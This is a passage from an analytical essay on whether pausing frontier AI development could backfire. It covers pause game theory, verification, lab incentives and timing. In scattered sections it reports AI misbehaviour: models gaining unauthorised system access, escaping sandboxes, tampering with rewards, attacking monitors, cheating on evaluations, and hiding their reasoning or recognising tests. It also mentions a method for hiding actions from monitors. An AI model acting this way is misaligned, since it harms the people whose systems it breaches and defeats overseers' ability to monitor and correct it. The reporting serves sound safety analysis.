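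Advocates of an international pause argue that if China also stopped, and inspectors could confirm it, the pause would cover the most important developer that would otherwise be outside it. Before the US-China AI talks in September 2026, the Center for American Progress, an American think tank, urged the two governments to begin discussing how to moderate the speed of development. It didn't expect a treaty, but it considered the talks urgent because AI development was accelerating and AI systems had recently gone rogue. It also saw signs that both governments might be open to the discussion. The Institute for Progress, another think tank, wants the two countries to use their dialogue to prepare verification measures, so that the option exists if they ever need it.

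AI Futures Project adds that the United States could slow AI development without waiting for a treaty. China might follow because it also wants AI to be safe. If China didn't follow, the United States could speed up again before losing its lead. That would require Americans to notice in time that China was catching up, and the government to be willing to end the slowdown.

Both governments would also have to want to keep an agreement. Roussel and colleagues analysed this as a game in which two states, a frontrunner and a laggard, each choose once whether to pause or race. A state gets 1 if it wins safely and 1 − W if its rival does, where W is the size of the winner's advantage. Both lose C if there is a catastrophe. The chance of catastrophe is 15% if the winner raced and zero if it paused. A state that races while the other pauses improves its chance of winning.

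If the rival pauses, a state also prefers to pause when

C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − e^(−B)) × (1 − P) − 1

Here P is the state's chance of winning when both make the same choice, and B measures how much racing improves its odds. If two equally capable states are in a winner-takes-all contest (W = 1) with B = 1.5, one of the paper's settings, each will join a mutual pause if catastrophe is at least 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. But if its rival is racing, a state will pause only if catastrophe is at least 8.9 times as bad. Between these values, both states would rather pause together than race together, but neither will pause unless it trusts the other to do so. Roussel and colleagues call this world "Trust". Below 1.6, both race, and above 8.9, each pauses whatever the other does.

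When one state has a lead, a fourth possibility arises, "Subversion", in which the frontrunner pauses while the laggard races. This is the clearest case of displacement. Suppose the lead gives the frontrunner an 88% chance of winning when both states make the same choice, and catastrophe is twice as bad as winning is good. The frontrunner then pauses because it is still likely to win, and the laggard races because it has no other realistic hope of winning. The frontrunner's chance of winning falls from 88% to 62%.

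Yet even here the pause lowers the risk of catastrophe, from 15% when both race to about 6%. This is because the model assumes that a state that wins after pausing carries no risk and that a racing laggard is exactly as dangerous as a racing frontrunner. It leaves out the third premise of the displacement argument, so a pause can't raise the risk in the model. With the same chances of winning, a solo pause would raise the total risk only if the laggard's risk were above about 51%, more than three times the frontrunner's 15%.

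Other assumptions also favour a moratorium. A state that "pauses" in this game can still win the race to build superintelligence, so pausing is less of a sacrifice than a real halt would be. One state always wins, so what the paper calls uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible is in effect luck in who wins. The game has only two states, ends with the first superintelligence, and allows no secret cheating. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge several of these simplifications, and expect that adding players would narrow the conditions under which pausing is rational. Two of the seven co-authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a prohibition on superintelligence.

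Whether the conditions hold depends on C, which represents how bad governments think a catastrophe would be. Roussel and colleagues think C is rising, and they cite the declaration that 28 countries signed at the Bletchley Park summit in 2023, the new government institutes for AI safety, and polling in which 64% of Americans opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable. Most of this evidence concerns experts, the public and earlier governments. Trump's statements in September 2026 suggest that the current American president doesn't see C as high enough for the conditions to hold.

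Gan studies secret cheating, which the moratorium game leaves out. In his example, a country's payoff is 2.5 if both countries pause, 1 if both race, and 3.2 if it advances secretly and the other doesn't respond in time. If inspectors catch a cheater in time, it ends up in a race and gets 1. Cheating stops being attractive once the chance of getting caught in time reaches about 32%, because the expected payoff is then 0.32 × 1 + 0.68 × 3.2, or about 2.5, the same as for pausing. Deterrence doesn't require near-perfect inspection. But at that detection rate, a country that cheated anyway would still succeed about two times in three, so other countries might want much better odds of catching it.

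The necessary inspections become more expensive as the pause continues. Computing power keeps accumulating, so a secret programme can catch up faster and inspectors have to find it sooner. In the main example, after 18.9 months, monitoring costs each country more than it gains from cooperating, so neither has a reason to continue. If monitoring costs half as much, the agreement remains worthwhile until about month 32, and if it costs twice as much, the countries never begin. They would therefore not voluntarily complete the mutual pauses of 24 and 36 months that lower the risk to 7% and 2%, unless monitoring becomes cheaper or the benefits of cooperation grow. Verified safety research by both countries increases those benefits and extends the limit to month 25.5.

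This game uses milder risks than the simulation, and they too are assumed. When Gan substitutes the simulation's risks, the leader at first prefers to let a cheater go ahead, because joining a race with an 80% chance of catastrophe would be worse. Its threat to restart development is then not credible, and no amount of monitoring deters cheating. After about six months of safety research, the risk of racing has fallen enough to make the threat credible, but the agreement remains worthwhile only until month 10.4. Fear of catastrophe can therefore make a government want a pause but leave it less able to enforce one.

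Agreements are harder to maintain between more similar countries. A country six months behind the leader but with equal computing power could catch up in 4.4 months without copying anything. At the main example's monitoring cost, the two countries would never have a workable agreement. Limits on China's access to chips would preserve the difference between the two countries and give inspectors more time. But the Global Times editorial already treated Amodei's proposals as hostile to China, so these limits could make Beijing less willing to sign.

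Even a durable agreement between the United States and China would not cover other countries or hidden data centres. AI Futures Project calls computing power that inspectors cannot reach "dark compute", and recommends acting now to keep it small. Developers who relied on it would probably start far behind the leaders, but they would matter most in a long pause, because better algorithms would reduce the number of chips they needed.

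## Whether a pause weakens safety-focused labs and safety research

A pause could weaken the companies and researchers that people count on to make AI safe, even if no foreign rival takes advantage of it. One argument is that the companies most willing to stop would lose revenue, staff and influence to less willing ones. Another is that safety researchers learn from frontier models, so halting their development would slow the research that a pause is meant to help. A law that stopped every company at once could prevent the more willing companies from losing ground to the others, but could still slow safety research.

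### What a careful company loses by stopping

A company that stops training new models can keep selling its old ones, but customers may move to a rival with a better model. With less revenue, the company can afford less computing power, and researchers who want to work at the frontier may leave. These losses can outlast the pause, because a company that has fallen behind has trouble catching up. It may also have less influence over the standards that regulators and other companies adopt.

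Anthropic has had some of this influence. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic published in 2023 set out levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each level required. Anthropic committed to pausing development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. GovAI says company frameworks like this became a foundation for California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

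Anthropic dropped its pause commitment on 24 February 2026. It explained that if one developer paused while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace" (Shapero, 2026, *Anthropic narrows AI safety policy pledge*). An executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made little sense if competitors were "blazing ahead" (Semafor, *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) instead relies on a safety roadmap and regular risk reports, with provisions for external review.

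This is good evidence that a company that had promised to stop came to fear the selection effect, but weaker evidence that the effect is large, since Anthropic also freed itself from an expensive obligation. Lawmakers mostly drew on these frameworks while the pledge was still in force, so Anthropic doesn't seem to have lost influence by promising to pause, though it might have by pausing for a long time. Every developer can use the same reasoning, because each can point to a competitor it considers less careful, and if they all accept it, none of them will stop.

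### What OpenAI and Anthropic stopped

Anthropic halted some of its work that summer even though it had dropped the pledge. Anthropic and OpenAI both stopped parts of their reinforcement learning (RL), in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens the behavior that scores well. Developers call a task and its scoring software an environment. The table draws on OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) and *Path to Astra* (2026), Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) and, for the last row, The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*.

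| Company | What it stopped | How long |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | RL training of its latest models intended for release | Two weeks, before 18 August |
| OpenAI | Its largest planned RL run | Until 28 August |
| Anthropic | Higher-risk RL environments for unreleased models | Several weeks; some were still off on 31 August |
| Anthropic | Outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models | From the July incidents until some time in August |
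| OpenAI | RL training and internal use of its frontier models | 11 days, until 1 October |

OpenAI said that meeting its new security standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it gave no figure for either. It estimated that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors. This extra computing power is still needed after a pause ends, and a rival that monitors less can use more of its computing power for development. Anthropic gave up more in the spring, before the incidents. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work, and its product teams stopped developing most new features. Most of the reassigned teams had finished this work by early summer.

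There is little sign that rivals gained much. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) suggested that the two companies might end up on different release schedules as both prepared to go public. But OpenAI began releasing its new model Astra on 3 September, less than four weeks after saying it would slow the model's development. Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that Astra surpassed Anthropic's most advanced models. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026), by the analyst firm Constellation Research, does say that OpenAI had been releasing models more slowly than its rivals, but this could have many causes.

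These pauses are a weak test of the selection argument. They were short and partial, and the two companies halted work at around the same time, so neither paused while the other continued at full speed. Companies are also most likely to pause when doing so would harm them little, so their voluntary pauses could look harmless even if a year-long one would ruin them.

The pauses were also hard to see from outside, and a company can't easily match a rival's restraint if it learns about the restraint only afterwards. In mid-August Anthropic said its most capable models wouldn't need a pause if it followed the safeguards in its latest report, and Axios presented the two companies as diverging. Two weeks later Anthropic disclosed that it, too, had halted some training.

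### Binding rules, and companies that speed up the race

A rule that bound every company would leave customers with no newer model to move to. Anthropic more or less accepts this reply to the selection argument. In its August post, it distinguishes a company's own decisions to put safety before speed from industry-wide coordination, and calls for lawful, verifiable coordination as soon as possible.

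A rule would need to have few loopholes to work this way. Nora Belrose predicted in the 2023 debate that companies would exploit the definition of a frontier model, for instance by building models with fewer parameters than the limit and using them more efficiently. A company that followed the spirit of the rule would then lose ground to one that followed only its wording. Rival countries outside the rule would also remain a problem.

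Another reply is that having a safety-focused company at the frontier may not lower risk. Its research and example may help, but a strong competitor also gives other companies a reason to hurry. Anthropic dropped its pledge because of its competitors, and OpenAI promoted Astra by comparing it with Anthropic's models, so each company adds to the pressure on the other. If a careful company adds more risk by speeding up its rivals' dangerous systems than its safety work removes, its decline would lower the overall risk. Nobody seems to have measured either effect.

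A lab's reputation for safety is also imperfect evidence that it is safer. Anthropic reported on 30 July that its Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents during outside testing. It blamed poor operational security and two alignment problems, one of which was a willingness to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task.

### Belrose's argument about feedback

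In *AI pause will likely backfire* (2023), Belrose argues that a pause would limit what alignment researchers can learn. Engineers almost never get a complex system right on the first try, so they have to watch how it behaves, correct it, and watch again. A pause in 2023 would have confined alignment researchers to models no stronger than GPT-4. Belrose thought developers could already align those models "pretty well", which would have left researchers little to learn from them.

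As evidence, she points to the years before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, which she calls the last "pause". Researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to experiment on, so they worked on theory, argued about philosophy and occasionally ran toy experiments. In her view, this work achieved very little, and some of it spread misleading ideas. She expected a new pause to bring another "winter", in which plausible but false theories would become orthodoxy because no experiment could refute them.

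Belrose also thinks alignment research and capabilities research are almost inseparable. Training on human feedback, for example, turned language models into assistants that were both better behaved and more useful. If the same experiments produce both kinds of progress, a government can't easily stop one without hindering the other.

Her confidence about GPT-4 rests partly on what she calls the white box argument. Researchers can inspect and change every connection in an artificial neural network, which nobody can do with a human brain. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts those connections during training, acts on the whole network. She argues that a secret plan to kill people would probably disappear because it wouldn't help the model earn good ratings. Users can still jailbreak a model, which means tricking it into saying something harmful. She considers this a failure of robustness,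 since people with good intentions can be tricked too.

Feedback is only part of her case. She would expect a pause to do more harm than good even if it helped alignment research overall, because of hardware overhang, displacement, and the risk of tyranny if a world government had to enforce it.

Many comments under Belrose's essay dispute its optimism about alignment. One reader argued that existing tools couldn't distinguish a model that would behave well in any reasonable environment from one that had only learned to behave well in training. If so, researchers still had a great deal to learn from GPT-4, because they couldn't yet carry out the first step of the feedback loop reliably. Belrose agreed that the question was how well training generalises to new situations, but thought the evidence from language models was encouraging.

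Others who replied accepted some of the drawbacks but defended the pause for what it might lead to. One commenter called it a stop-gap until stronger international regulation was in place. Belrose answered that supporters couldn't assume a pause would lead to such regulation, and should ask whether one that didn't would be worse than no pause. A reader of the LessWrong version thought the main question was whether other countries would join. Bensinger (2023), in *Comments on Manheim's "What's in a Pause?"*, argued for pausing large training runs through a multilateral agreement. Such an agreement would reduce displacement, but researchers would still have only existing models to study.

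### What stronger models have taught researchers

Experience since 2023 supports Belrose's view that researchers need to see real systems fail. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (July 2026) describes how limited internal use of a model built for long tasks exposed new kinds of failure that earlier tests had missed. In response, OpenAI paused access to the model and built new tests. Researchers couldn't have learned much about such failures from GPT-4, because it couldn't work alone for long enough.

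OpenAI also used the Hugging Face break-in to test later models. It took the hardest tasks from the evaluation its agents had tried to beat and set traps around them to see whether a model would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving the task. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model run without its usual safeguards, attempted such attacks in 56% of tests, while Astra never did. This is the kind of loop Belrose describes, though OpenAI ran the tests itself and was testing for a failure it already knew about. In September, an OpenAI research model still used a configuration error to gain limited internet access.

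Her claim that alignment was in good shape has held up less well. Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 real RL environments in which models had cheated or could cheat. In simulations, the resulting model broke out of its sandbox, attacked outside systems, tampered with its own reward and, to satisfy a grader, gave advice on building biological weapons. Gradient descent strengthened harmful tendencies that helped the model score, though it may well remove tendencies that don't. The experiment doesn't show that models form secret long-term plans. Anthropic has also acknowledged that its tests before release gave no warning of misalignment as severe as that in its July incidents.

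Researchers also need time to act on what they learn. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic was producing RL environments faster than it could check them, and reviewers sometimes wrongly dismissed its automated warnings. In April it froze all changes to these environments for about a month. It found problems in more than 10% of them and fixed those before reinstating them. Anthropic's difficulty at that point was a backlog of known problems, which a newer model would probably have added to.

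### Anthropic's automated alignment researchers

Frontier models are also tools for safety research. *Alignment is not solved* argues that even if AI systems can't replace researchers' judgment, automating the engineering would let researchers get far more done. If so, a pause would delay better research assistants as well as better models to study.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, tested how much current models can do. They gave Claude Opus 4.8 ten known alignment failures to fix, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task). For each failure, four AI agents surveyed the literature, and then five others worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent repeatedly:

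- proposed a training method and wrote it up before seeing any results;
- submitted the code to an AI monitor that checked for rule-breaking;
- trained a small open-weight model for about 30 minutes on one chip;
- sent the trained model to a separate evaluator and shared the score with the other agents.

The evaluator used three to five safety benchmarks and rejected any method that significantly reduced the model's general abilities. The agents couldn't see the test questions or train the small model to copy a stronger one.

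The score measures how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result a method closes. In Anthropic's summary of the study, scores range from 26% to 96% across the ten failures. For every failure, the top method also beat the original model on a benchmark the agents had never been told about. The methods chosen for further testing still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large.

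Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to propose methods for seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human proposal on all seven, and the agents took 6.4 hours on average to beat it. The comparison favored the agents, because the humans couldn't test and improve their ideas. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 attempts, so luck inflates it.

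Another experiment more closely resembled how a company might use such agents. Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet received most of its alignment training. Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours, and the best closed 65% of the gap. The released version of Opus 4.8, which had received Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

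All of this concerns failures that researchers already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues didn't test whether the improvements would survive extensive RL on other tasks, the kind of training that Anthropic suspects contributed to its incidents. They found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, mostly by rerunning the same method to try to get a better score by chance, and warn that an agent trying harder to cheat might escape detection. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic study by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, also found that agents outperformed human researchers, in that case at training a strong model with only a weaker model's supervision.

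Much alignment research has no such score. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) argues that AI agents could produce convincing safety research containing serious errors that neither people nor other agents notice. Developers would then be confident that a misaligned model was aligned.

The study supports both sides of the knowledge argument. A pause in 2023 would have left researchers without a tool like Opus 4.8, but a pause now would let them keep it, and the main experiments needed nothing larger. The same model served as the researcher in all of those experiments, so they don't show how much a stronger one would add. Chen and colleagues expect that some harder failures will appear only when models work for days at a time. Studying these would take many long runs, so alignment might improve more slowly than capabilities. That is a reason to give researchers more time,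 although some of those failures may not exist in today's models.

### When slower learning would make a pause backfire

The extra time from a pause can make up for slower safety research. Let P be the length of the pause and L the lasting delay to dangerous AI. Let f be the speed of safety research during the pause as a fraction of its normal speed. The pause adds fP months' worth of research, but if developers catch up afterwards, researchers lose P − L months of work with advancing models. The total therefore increases if

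f > 1 − L/P

If a 12-month pause delays dangerous AI by the full 12 months, even very slow research during the pause is a gain. If the lasting delay is only six months, research must run at more than half its normal speed for the pause to help. If overhang cancels the delay completely, research must run faster than normal. Slower learning alone therefore makes a pause less useful but doesn't make it backfire. Researchers would end up knowing less only if developers also caught up quickly afterwards, or if researchers learned things that are false, as Belrose feared.

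The formula gives every month of research equal value. Someone who thinks researchers would learn more in a month with nearly dangerous models than in a year with today's would need a higher f to count the pause as a gain.

Safety research could also speed up if companies moved people and computing power to it. During its September pause, OpenAI used teams of AI agents to attack its own research environments. The agents escaped sandboxes and reached the live internet through previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI fixed before resuming training. Earlier in 2026, METR and Redwood Research, which evaluate AI safety, had found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI says it has patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups haven't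 verified this. Safety researchers evidently still have plenty to do on existing systems.

### Exempting safety work

A pause could let safety research continue while other training stops. OpenAI did something like this in August, when it moved safety and alignment work to its new secure environments first. A limit on training compute would also exempt much safety research automatically. Each of the 30-minute training runs in Chen and colleagues' main experiments used at most about 2 × 10¹⁸ operations, roughly one five-millionth of a 10²⁵ cap.

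Safety research that requires a new frontier model is harder to exempt from a pause. To test whether a fix still works in the next generation, researchers would have to train a more capable model. If companies could label such a run safety research, the exemption would become a loophole. Governments could approve each project individually, but Belrose expected this to slow safety research much as drug regulation slows medicine. Allowing all work below a compute cap would avoid that delay but exclude the experiments that most need a stronger model.

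## How timing and length could reverse the effect

The same pause could do more good in one year than in another, because researchers learn more from some models than from others. Its length also matters, because a halt can disrupt companies and alarm rivals within weeks, while much of the safety work takes years. In the invented example below, an expert considers a proposal for all the leading American and Chinese companies to stop frontier training under inspection and resume on a fixed date. The expert varies only the start and length of the pause. The middle columns give three parts of D, in percentage points.

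| Start | Length | Better safety work | Rush to resume | Leaks and cheating | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 1 year | −0.5 | +1 | +0.2 | +0.7 |
| 2027 | 3 months | −0.2 | +0.6 | 0 | +0.4 |
| 2027 | 1 year | −3 | +1 | +0.5 | −1.5 |
| 2027 | 10 years | −7 | +2 | +7 | +2 |
| 2030 | 1 year | −0.5 | +1 | +2 | +2.5 |

The expert holds the same beliefs about AI in every row. When a pause starts in 2023, the models are too weak to teach researchers much. A three-month pause is too short to finish much research, but companies still rush to be first on the restart date. During a ten-year pause, cheaper chips and better algorithms make dangerous training feasible for secret projects. When a pause starts in 2030, companies have already built the dangerous systems, and many people have copies.

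Someone who expected no rush to resume would think the 2023 pause and the three-month pause both help slightly. The ten-year pause would seem most helpful to someone who expected no cheating. Similarly, in Gan's model, longer pauses are safer, up to 36 months, if both countries comply.

### Whether 2023 was too early

Holden Karnofsky, who worked at Open Philanthropy, changed his mind about pausing because AI had changed. *We're Not Ready* (Karnofsky, 2023) describes the regulation he would expect if everyone shared his views. It would halt general capabilities work worldwide, as well as major algorithmic advances and production of the most useful chips. He hadn't thought so a few years earlier, but by October 2023 he believed that researchers could learn a huge amount from the best models, and he could no longer rule out that a modestly larger one would be catastrophic. He also worried that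 thieves could take a model that was safe when trained and later make it dangerous with better post-training. He discloses that he is married to Anthropic's president and has a financial interest in both Anthropic and OpenAI through her.

Amodei disagrees about how much researchers could learn from the models of 2023, and later experience partly supports him. Karnofsky's other reason doesn't depend on how much they could learn. The next generations of models caused no catastrophe, so a pause in 2023 would probably have prevented little harm in the years that followed, though nobody could be sure of that at the time.

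The alignment researcher Paul Christiano took a position between these two in the same month. In *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (Christiano, 2023), he wrote that a pause would be needed at some point if protective measures didn't improve. He thought pausing immediately would be safest in an ideal world, but he considered it "defensible" for a company or country to continue because the current risk was low, provided it had a good enough plan for detecting danger and reacting to it. One commenter, who had helped draft the testing method in Anthropic's policy, agreed that this was defensible for a single company or country but didn't think it was sensible for the world as a whole.

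Christiano thought that who paused mattered as much as when. He expected that a global, lasting and enforced pause that also covered hardware would significantly reduce risk. He called the effect of a Western pause on large training runs that didn't limit new hardware "more ambiguous", because of hardware overhang and displacement.

Both men supported responsible scaling policies like Anthropic's original one, in which the company promised to pause if its safeguards weren't ready. Under such a promise, test results determine when the pause begins, so no one has to guess the right date. Christiano thought very good policies of this kind, backed by international regulation, might cut risk tenfold. But the tests have to detect the danger in time, and the company has to keep its promise when stopping becomes expensive. Anthropic dropped its promise in 2026, which supports Christiano's view that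 voluntary policies couldn't replace regulation and makes relying on a trigger riskier than it seemed in 2023.

### Whether a pause uses up political support

An early pause could also raise risk by making a later, more useful pause less likely. Suppose a pause today would lower risk by 1 point, and a pause in three years would lower it by 10. If nobody pauses today, the later pause has a 30% chance of happening. If today's pause makes the public feel misled and that chance falls to 15%, the expected loss is 0.15 × 10 = 1.5 points, so today's pause raises risk by 0.5 points overall. If it instead sets a precedent and the chance rises to 45%, today's pause lowers risk by 2.5 points. Today's pause raises risk overall only if it cuts the later one's chance by more than 10 percentage points.

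Karnofsky fears that a temporary ban on large training runs, with other progress continuing, could end because people felt its advocates had "cried wolf". Progress might then be much faster than if there had been no ban, and the international race more intense. But he thinks a moratorium passed by the US Congress, with broad public support, would probably be good even if enforcement was weak at first and no other country had joined. It would show the world how serious the threat was, which could lead to better enforcement and more work on safety.

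He expects a pause by executive order to be bad if enforcement is spotty and the next administration is likely to overturn it. He has little confidence in either judgment. The two cases also differ in public support and in how other countries would read them, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of length. The comparison does suggest that a pause is more likely to build public support if it starts with some.

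In June 2026 the American government halted a leading model for the first time, though it stopped the model's availability and not its training. According to Gilman's *Waiting for the AI Chernobyl*, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 three days after release because of its alarming cyberattack abilities, then lifted the restrictions a couple of weeks later. In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, the podcast host Liron Shapira called the government's reasoning boneheaded but welcomed the precedent, arguing that nobody can now claim that government action is unimaginable. Prakash Narayanan agreed on the same programme that the industry had been deluded to think itself untouchable, but he warned that such unstructured intervention looks selective, even vengeful, and makes people in technology mistrust the government.

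Support for slowing AI grew in the months that followed. *Two missing pieces in the AI safety discussion* reports that by September, Barack Obama was urging Democrats to focus on AI risk and Senator Bernie Sanders was drafting a ban on superintelligence with 20-year prison sentences. Rodriguez (2026), in *Why Silicon Valley can’t slow down AI on its own*, reports that two thirds of Americans think AI is moving too fast.

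None of this suggests that support is running out. But the summer's break-ins would probably have raised support whatever effect the earlier halts had, and those halts cost the public almost nothing. A year-long pause that hurt people's savings, followed by no visible disaster, would test support much more. People might conclude that the pause had worked, or that there had never been any danger.

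### Whether the events of 2026 answer the "too early" claim

Some people who once accepted delay now think it is time to act. *Humanity's Flight 93 Moment* (2026) describes political inaction as justifiable while nobody knew whether AI's abilities would match the claims. The essay bases its case for immediate action on that summer's events: AI solved major open problems in mathematics, rogue AIs committed what the writer counts as at least 20 felonies, and companies began training models whose reasoning people can't read. Amodei also wrote in September that "over the last few months" he had become convinced of the need to slow down.

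These events seriously weaken the claim that there is nothing dangerous to study yet, but some experts still think a pause would be premature. Tim Fist and Saif Khan of the Institute for Progress take seriously the companies' claim that they are close to automating AI research. But in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, Fist and Khan see substantial uncertainty and recommend low-regret preparations in case a slowdown proves necessary. In *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, his commentary on the July letter from AI company employees, Zvi accepts that reasonable people can disagree about whether intervention is needed imminently, even after the Hugging Face attack.

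A pause could also come before inspectors are able to verify it. Jeremie and Edouard Harris, who founded the security research company Gladstone AI, expect Donald Trump and Xi Jinping to negotiate a halt only after a rogue AI causes many deaths. In Shapira's *“AI Chernobyl” Will Scare Trump and Xi To Order An Immediate Pause*, Jeremie Harris says that the United States doesn't yet have the technology to confirm that China has stopped. If he is right, developers would be more likely to evade a pause today than one that began after that technology was built. This objection is stronger than the one about weak models, and the incidents of 2026 did not resolve it. It applies less to a halt that depends only on American companies, which American officials can already inspect.

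Waiting to pause is also dangerous. Next year's models will always be more informative than this year's, so anyone who says it is too early to pause should be able to name a capability or an incident that would justify pausing. The computer scientist Stuart Russell told Gilman that the chief executive of one AI company, whom he wouldn't name, doesn't expect governments to step in before a "Chernobyl-scale disaster". The executive considered that the best case, because the alternative was a larger, irreversible disaster. A pause that begins only after such a disaster can't prevent it, and the first disaster may be too large to learn from.

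### Too short to help

A brief pause can raise risk only if the disruption it causes, such as a rush to restart or an advantage for developers who never stopped, outweighs the safety work done during it. If the disruption is small, a brief pause does little good or harm.

How much can be done in a few weeks depends on the task. Anthropic's month-long freeze in April 2026 was long enough to repair its faulty training environments. Rodriguez describes a less successful case, the safety testing of Astra around the time of OpenAI's summer halt. The testers found that Astra could tell about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told someone was reading it. They told OpenAI they couldn't determine whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway. The halt gave the company time to tighten its security, but was far too short for anyone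 to invent a test that a model can't recognise.

Karnofsky thought in 2023 that adequate information security could take years, and that nobody could predict when the necessary breakthroughs in alignment would come. If so, the six-month pause that the Future of Life Institute requested would have covered only a small part of the work. Most of the benefit might also come at the end, when a method works or an inspection system starts operating. A pause that ended just before that point could bring little of that benefit despite having all the drawbacks.

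A commenter on Christiano's essay doubted that even a few years would be enough to cut risk tenfold, because the outcome depends largely on how hard alignment turns out to be. The commenter expected a strong international treaty, if it came into force, to reduce the probability of an AI catastrophe from about 60% to about 50%. This is a direct estimate of the effect on risk, but it comes from one person in a comment thread. Christiano replied that very good policies would require a much longer pause if alignment proved extremely difficult. He also thought that a $10 trillion industry that had stopped for years over safety would put vastly more effort into the problem. They disagreed about both how much time people would get and how much they would achieve in it.

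One remedy is to end a pause only when a set condition is met. Under Karnofsky's ideal pause, developers would resume once it was clear how to progress a little further with negligible catastrophic risk, then stop again before going beyond that point. He thinks this cycle could plausibly last decades or more. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought*, a summary of the 2023 debate, mentions pausing only until the government has set up a regulator. Governments could meet this more modest condition much sooner, but a new regulator wouldn't by itself make any model safer.

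In *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, the AI safety researcher Geoffrey Irving (2026) defends a pause in which one company stops training on its own, moves its staff to alignment and product work, and resumes training if others don't follow. He wants the condition for resuming because it protects against displacement by limiting how much ground the company can lose. But it also means that the pause could end before the safety work is done, and someone has to judge whether others are following. Irving notes that companies tend not to act on such ambiguous evidence. He is writing about promises to pause if others do, but a promise to resume if they don't has the same weakness.

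### Whether a pause would ever end

Conditions for restarting can also be impossible to meet. Matthew Barnett argued in the 2023 debate that governments would probably extend a temporary pause by default, because nobody knows how to prove that an AI isn't hiding its intentions. He doubted that companies could provide such proof within decades. Governments might also fear that lifting the ban would cause a jump in capabilities, because unused chips had accumulated.

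He gave a 10% to 50% chance that society would delay advanced AI by more than ten years through legal restrictions with no predictable end. He thought such a pause would probably do more harm than good, but he was quite uncertain about a brief one. Someone could therefore be undecided about a six-month pause and oppose a thirty-year one.

In *Live disagreements with people around me*, Katja Grace (2026), a co-founder of AI Impacts, says she thinks people worry far too much about a permanent pause in AI development. She considers it unlikely that a halt would last for an extremely long time, because people won't forget about AI if it is as valuable as its supporters believe. She compares those who worry about this to someone on fire who refuses to let anyone put out the flames in case they can never get warm again. In her view, they trust themselves to make good decisions but assume that future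 generations won't be able to.

Her prediction and Matthew Barnett's could both be right. A ban with no set end date would count as indefinite under his definition even if it delayed AI by only 15 years, which most people wouldn't call "extremely long".

There are historical examples to support each view. The 1974 halt to DNA experiments ended within about a year, but Germany's three-month suspension of nuclear power after the Fukushima accident in 2011 became part of a permanent phase-out. Bans on human cloning have also lasted, but few people or governments would gain much from breaking them. American nuclear power is a better match for AI because the technology was plainly useful. *Pause For Thought* credits the Nuclear Regulatory Commission with preventing any new plants from 1975 to 2023. This is an overstatement, because many reactors already under construction opened after 1975, but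 capacity has been roughly flat since 1990. Countries that gave up nuclear power could burn coal or gas instead. They might find it harder to go without advanced AI if a rival had it, which favours Grace's view.

*Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026), posted on LessWrong twenty days after Grace's post, argues nearly the opposite. It attributes recent progress mainly to a huge rise in investment, which depends on momentum and market sentiment. A pause would break that momentum and probably bring on an "AI winter", in which only slow improvements in computer chips would drive progress. The post presents never building superintelligence as worse than a moderate existential risk.

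Even if investors did lose interest, cheaper chips would eventually make another attempt affordable, so a winter could last decades without being permanent. The argument also conflicts with the fear of overhang, because if investment collapses during a pause, developers won't restart with a sudden leap. A critic can think either outcome is possible but shouldn't count the full harm of both.

A very long pause is also an odd example of backfire, because AI can't cause a catastrophe while nobody builds dangerous AI. D could still become positive if the pause eventually failed. Matthew Barnett expects the cost of training human-level AI to fall so far that only a worldwide police state could enforce a ban for more than a few decades. Without a police state, the ban would probably end when some country or secret project broke it, as in the ten-year row of the table. Even if a police state kept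 the ban in place, D could be positive for anyone who counts lasting tyranny as a catastrophe. Barnett would accept a police state if an AI catastrophe were clearly imminent, but he didn't think the evidence showed that it was.

D excludes the loss of AI's benefits. It also excludes dangers that AI might have helped to prevent, such as natural pandemics, unless "catastrophe" covers disasters that AI didn't cause. Suppose it does cover them, these other dangers carry a 0.1% chance of human extinction each year, and safe advanced AI would remove four fifths of that risk. Each year of delay would then add about 0.08 percentage points of risk. At that rate, a delay of about 100 years would cancel an 8-point reduction in AI risk from the pause, and a delay of 12 or 13 years would cancel a 1-point reduction.

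## How survey questions capture or hide the sign

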